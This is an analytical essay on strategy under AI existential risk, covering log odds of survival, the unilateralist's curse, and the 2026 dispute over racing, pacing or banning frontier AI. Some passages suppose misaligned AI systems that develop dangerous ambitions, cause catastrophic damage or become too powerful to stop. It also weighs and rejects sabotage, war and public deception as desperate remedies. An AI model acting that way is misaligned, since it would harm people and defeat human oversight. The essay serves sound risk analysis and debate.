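The odds of an event are its probability p divided by 1 − p, so a 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, here about −2.9. To turn log odds x back into a probability, use

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The probability of survival, p, is a logistic function of its log odds, an S-curve like the ones for pea plants and losing leaders. The slope is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.05 at 5% and 0.001 at 0.1%. Work that improves the log odds by a small fixed amount therefore raises the chance of survival about five times as much at 50% as at 5%, and 250 times as much as at 0.1%. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when the chance seemed close to 50%. He proposed counting log odds partly for motivation, because few people can get excited about doubling a chance that rounds to zero.

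The curve is convex below 50% and concave above it, so whether more variance helps depends on which side of 50% humanity starts. The table shows a gamble with an even chance of adding or subtracting two units of log odds, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 7.4.

| Chance of survival now | If the gamble fails | If it succeeds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 28% | 14% |
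| 50% | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| 95% | 72% | 99.3% | 86% |

If the chance of survival starts at 5%, the gamble nearly triples it on average, but if it starts at 95%, the gamble lowers it by an average of nine percentage points. Two people could agree about how a plan would change the log odds of survival and still disagree about whether to try it, because one thinks survival is very unlikely and the other thinks it is very likely.

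Someone who took Yudkowsky's definition of dignity literally would be indifferent to the gamble in every row, because the average log odds stay the same. Maximizing dignity can also conflict with maximizing the chance of survival. Suppose a plan is equally likely to raise that chance from 5% to 11% or lower it to 0.2%. The average chance rises to 5.6%, so someone who wants humanity to survive should accept the plan. But the average log odds fall by 1.2, the same fall as a certain drop to 1.5%, so someone maximizing dignity should refuse it.

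When a reader raised this problem, Yudkowsky replied that in the long run people should maximize the probability of survival itself. He meant log odds as a short-term guide, and compared following it to staking only a fraction of one's money when there will be more bets later. This is a reasonable defense if many separate improvements can build on each other. Ten improvements that each double the odds would raise a 0.1% chance of survival to 51%, and it would be a mistake to give that up for one lucky jump to 0.7%. The defense fails if only one opportunity is left, just as the Kelly rule fails for a gambler who needs to double her money in a single round.

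### Playing to your outs

Ladish agrees with Yudkowsky's strategy but dislikes its name, "dying with dignity". He finds the phrase depressing, and it makes him think of terminally ill patients who have accepted death. He prefers "playing to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly does this by working out which draws could still win and planning for one of them, however unlikely.

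Suppose a card player will lose next turn unless she draws one of three cards from the 30 left in her deck, and those cards can save her only if she prepares for them now. Preparing gives her a 10% chance of avoiding defeat. Using the turn to limit the damage gives her no chance, and a narrow defeat counts the same as a heavy one.

Nobody knows exactly which actions could prevent catastrophe, and Ladish says that playing to your outs may mostly mean looking for such actions. He suggests searching for ways to align AI, finding exceptionally talented researchers, and developing policies that would slow an arms race. He thinks any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so it can make sense to work on one of them while doubting that the others will happen. This differs from assuming that the others will happen just because the alternative is unpleasant.

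Some of Ladish's readers thought the card game was a dangerous comparison. Unlike a Magic player, who knows what is in her deck, a person worried about AI knows only the outs she has thought of, and may ruin others without noticing. Suppose she sees one route with a 2% chance of saving the world, and has a drastic plan that would double that chance. If the routes she hasn't noticed have a combined 6% chance and her plan halves it, the total falls from about 8% to about 7%, while she believes she has doubled humanity's chances.

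### How long shots go wrong

Yudkowsky himself warns against wishful thinking. Someone with a clever scheme may argue that everyone should act as if it will work, because they are all dead if it doesn't. He answers that people rarely stop at one such assumption. When they meet another unwelcome possibility, they decide that they are doomed if it is true, and assume it away too. If a plan relies on three independent assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true, there is only a 0.8% chance that all three are true.

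He also thinks that in an unfamiliar and hostile field, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has no chance. That is too sweeping as a rule, but there is good reason to lower such estimates, because a desperate person who considers many plans and picks the most promising will often pick the one whose difficulties she has underestimated most. She may then dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. The German admirals answered the chancellor's doubts about their submarine campaign in much the same way.

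Extreme remedies also tend to have side effects that are easy to overlook. One reader of Yudkowsky's post could imagine a world war being a great thing, because each side would destroy the other's data centers and chip factories. Such a war might delay dangerous AI by a few years, but it would kill an enormous number of people and probably end the international cooperation that any lasting solution would need. Yudkowsky objects to deceiving the public for similar reasons. If a real opportunity came, the people who had lied would need others to believe them.

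Some long shots do no harm when they fail, and Yudkowsky told a reader that he was much more cheerful about "Hail Mary" strategies of this kind. If twenty independent research projects each have a 1% chance of success, there is an 18% chance that at least one succeeds, and the failures waste only money and time. A bad default outcome is therefore a better argument for funding unusual research than for sabotage or war.

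### When the most extreme estimate decides

A drastic plan may need only one person to carry it out. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several well-meaning people who can each start a project that affects everyone. They show that if each follows her own judgment, the project goes ahead more often than it should. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

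A simple version of the model shows why. Give a harmful project a true value of −1. Each person estimates the value with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and acts if her estimate is above zero. One person makes this mistake 16% of the time. If n people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − Φ(1)^n

where Φ(1) is about 0.84. With five people the chance is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. None of them is reckless or selfish. The project simply needs only one supporter, and the supporter will be whoever has made the largest error in its favor. If the five voted and followed the majority, the harmful project would go ahead only 3% of the time.

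If ten groups disagree about how likely catastrophe is by default, the most pessimistic group has the strongest reason to try something desperate, and its estimate is also the most likely to be too pessimistic.

Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) starts from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding below her own estimate. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that the unilateralist's curse does not apply to all agents. If each of the five people acted only when her estimate was above about 1.1, rather than zero, the chance of the harmful project going ahead would fall from 58% to 9%. A project with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 95% of the time. But choosing the right cutoff requires knowing how many others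 could act and how independent their errors are.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people often benefit from acts that society would not have approved, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support a rule of conformity. This objection is good for ordinary inventions, since others can copy the successes and drop the failures, but it is much weaker for a project that could start a nuclear war or launch a dangerous AI, because a single failure may be irreversible.

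If everyone had a veto, the group would make the opposite mistake and often reject good projects. In the model, five people who each have a veto would approve the project worth +1 only 42% of the time. Requiring broad but not unanimous agreement avoids most errors of both kinds.

### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell before turning to AI, thinks humanity may not be near the bottom of the curve. In 2023 he argued that "success without dignity" was possible, and put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries.

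In Karnofsky's story, the first AI systems with roughly human ability are fairly easy to align. They have learned from human writing, so they may already understand what a supervisor means by a request, and a little more training may make them act on it. Developers also use simple precautions, such as training a second AI to argue that the first is dangerous. Safe systems then greatly outnumber unsafe ones and can do much of the remaining safety research, fix weaknesses in computer security, or demonstrate the danger in a way that convinces governments to act.

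He expects all this to look messy up close, as he thinks most successful human projects do. If he is right, many modest efforts, including better security, clearer communication with the public and even imperfect regulation, can each improve the odds. People who expect to need a miracle would tend to neglect such work and concentrate on finding brilliant researchers.

Karnofsky discusses three main objections: that AI could pass human ability too quickly for this to work, that capable systems might develop dangerous ambitions by default, and that a few misaligned systems could do catastrophic damage even if safe ones outnumbered them. He thinks each is plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. But if each had a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be only a 22% chance that all three were wrong. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the chance of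 survival is close to 0%, but it doesn't show that the chance is close to 90%.

### How sure a pessimist has to be

Suppose humanity's chance of survival without a drastic plan is either 5% or 90%, depending on whether Yudkowsky or a confident optimist is right. The plan would make the chance 30% in either case. If q is the probability that the pessimist is right, the plan improves the average chance of survival only if

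0.30 > 0.05 × q + 0.90 × (1 − q)

which means that q must be above 60/85, or about 71%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not could still be wrong to take the gamble. It gains 25 percentage points if the pessimist is right but loses 60 if the optimist is.

The pessimist would have to be at least 94% likely to be right for a plan with a 10% chance of success, but only 47% for one with a 50% chance. These figures don't account for the unilateralist's curse, which gives anyone with an unusually gloomy estimate a reason to lower it before comparing it with the limit.

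Research into how dangerous AI is can be worth more than a drastic plan, as long as the plan is still available afterwards. A person who thinks the pessimist is 71% likely to be right has a 30% chance of survival whether she gambles or not. If she could learn who was right before deciding, she would gamble only if it was the pessimist, and her average chance of survival would rise to about 48%.

### Racing, pacing or a ban

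In late 2026, the AI industry and its critics were debating whether to race ahead with more capable systems, slow down, or stop. The probabilities of human survival in the table are invented, and they vary with how hard it is to make superintelligence safe.

| Course | If safety is very hard | If safety is fairly easy |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 2% | 85% |
| Pacing | 10% | 90% |
| Ban | 40% | 70% |

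A ban can fail because someone breaks it or because enforcing it leads to war, so it is risky in either column. Someone sure that safety is very hard would think the ban worth trying despite its low chance of success, while someone sure that safety is fairly easy would think it likely to turn out well but an unnecessary risk. On these numbers, the ban gives a higher average chance of survival than pacing if safety is at least 40% likely to be very hard, so the case for it does not then require anyone to value variance.

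In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and that countries should agree to stop trying to build one. MIRI had already announced in 2024 that policy and communication would probably take priority over its own research. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, launching a superintelligence before a rival does is hardly a gamble, because there is almost no chance of a good outcome.

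In a 2023 article, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, Yudkowsky called for an international ban that governments would be willing to enforce by destroying a rogue data center, even at some added risk of nuclear war. One reader pointed out that supporting a treaty with real enforcement does not excuse private acts of desperation. The unilateralist's curse supports that distinction, because one person can commit sabotage without anyone else's agreement, while a treaty needs many governments to agree.

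Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has a different view of the default outcome. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. The belief could help bring about doom if it led people to give up or take desperate gambles. But a person can think catastrophe very likely without thinking it inevitable, and Yudkowsky advises against both giving up and desperate gambles.

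In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they improve AI so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. But he also argued that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, so on this view a ban is a gamble that nobody worse will build it.

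The choice between racing and pacing depends largely on that rival. Suppose a careful developer would cause a catastrophe with 20% probability if it raced, and could reduce this to 10% by slowing down. A careless rival would cause one with 40% probability. If r is the chance that slowing down lets the rival finish first, pacing is safer when

0.10 × (1 − r) + 0.40 × r < 0.20

which is true when r is below one third. Someone who thinks the rival is just behind will therefore regard pacing as the gamble, and someone who thinks the lead is comfortable will regard racing as one. An agreement that slowed the rival too would lower r, so it could make pacing safer for both.

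### The dispute over how much to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes his proposals for a law, which include requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, although they could use it for safety work immediately. Regulators could also block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic would wait 14 days, as an experiment, and had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

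Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the waiting periods but thinks they fall far short. A model from his AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, predicts that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week delay in training would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland considers the two-to-three-day figure slightly too low and the two-month estimate highly uncertain.

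The benefit of two extra months depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. Two months would reduce a 20% risk to about 16% at the fastest rate in Bostrom's models of the best time to launch, but would barely change it if research reduced it by 10% a year.

Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

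An advantage of Lifland's plan is that a failed pause can be ended, whereas a launch can't be undone. The plan also tests whether China will agree to a pause instead of relying on an assumption. The disadvantage is that China could use the pause to catch up, which matters most if a Chinese system would be much more dangerous than an American one. If making AI safe takes many years, a lead of a few months helps little, so the pause risks little. If developers could do it within a few months, as a confident optimist might believe, the same lead could be decisive.

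Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, rightly complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. People's choices surely affect the risk, as Amodei says, but this doesn't show that careful work would make the risk small. Yudkowsky could agree that choices matter and still think that every way of building superintelligence soon is close to hopeless.

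Other critics doubt that the industry is slowing down. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, so outsiders can't check the delay. It adds that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. That risk makes the delay fairly believable, but outsiders still can't tell how much it slowed the company.

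AI companies' commercial motives complicate the dispute further. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Like the owners of a failing bank, AI companies could gain from a risk that falls mostly on others, but they might also gain from a slowdown that saved them money or held back competitors. These motives are a reason to check a company's estimate of the danger independently, whichever course the company recommends.

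Within hours of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such a limit would help if systems just below it were safe and could give people warning of the dangers above it. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the worst faults may not appear until a system is already too powerful to stop. If so, developers would have to set the limit without knowing where the danger begins.
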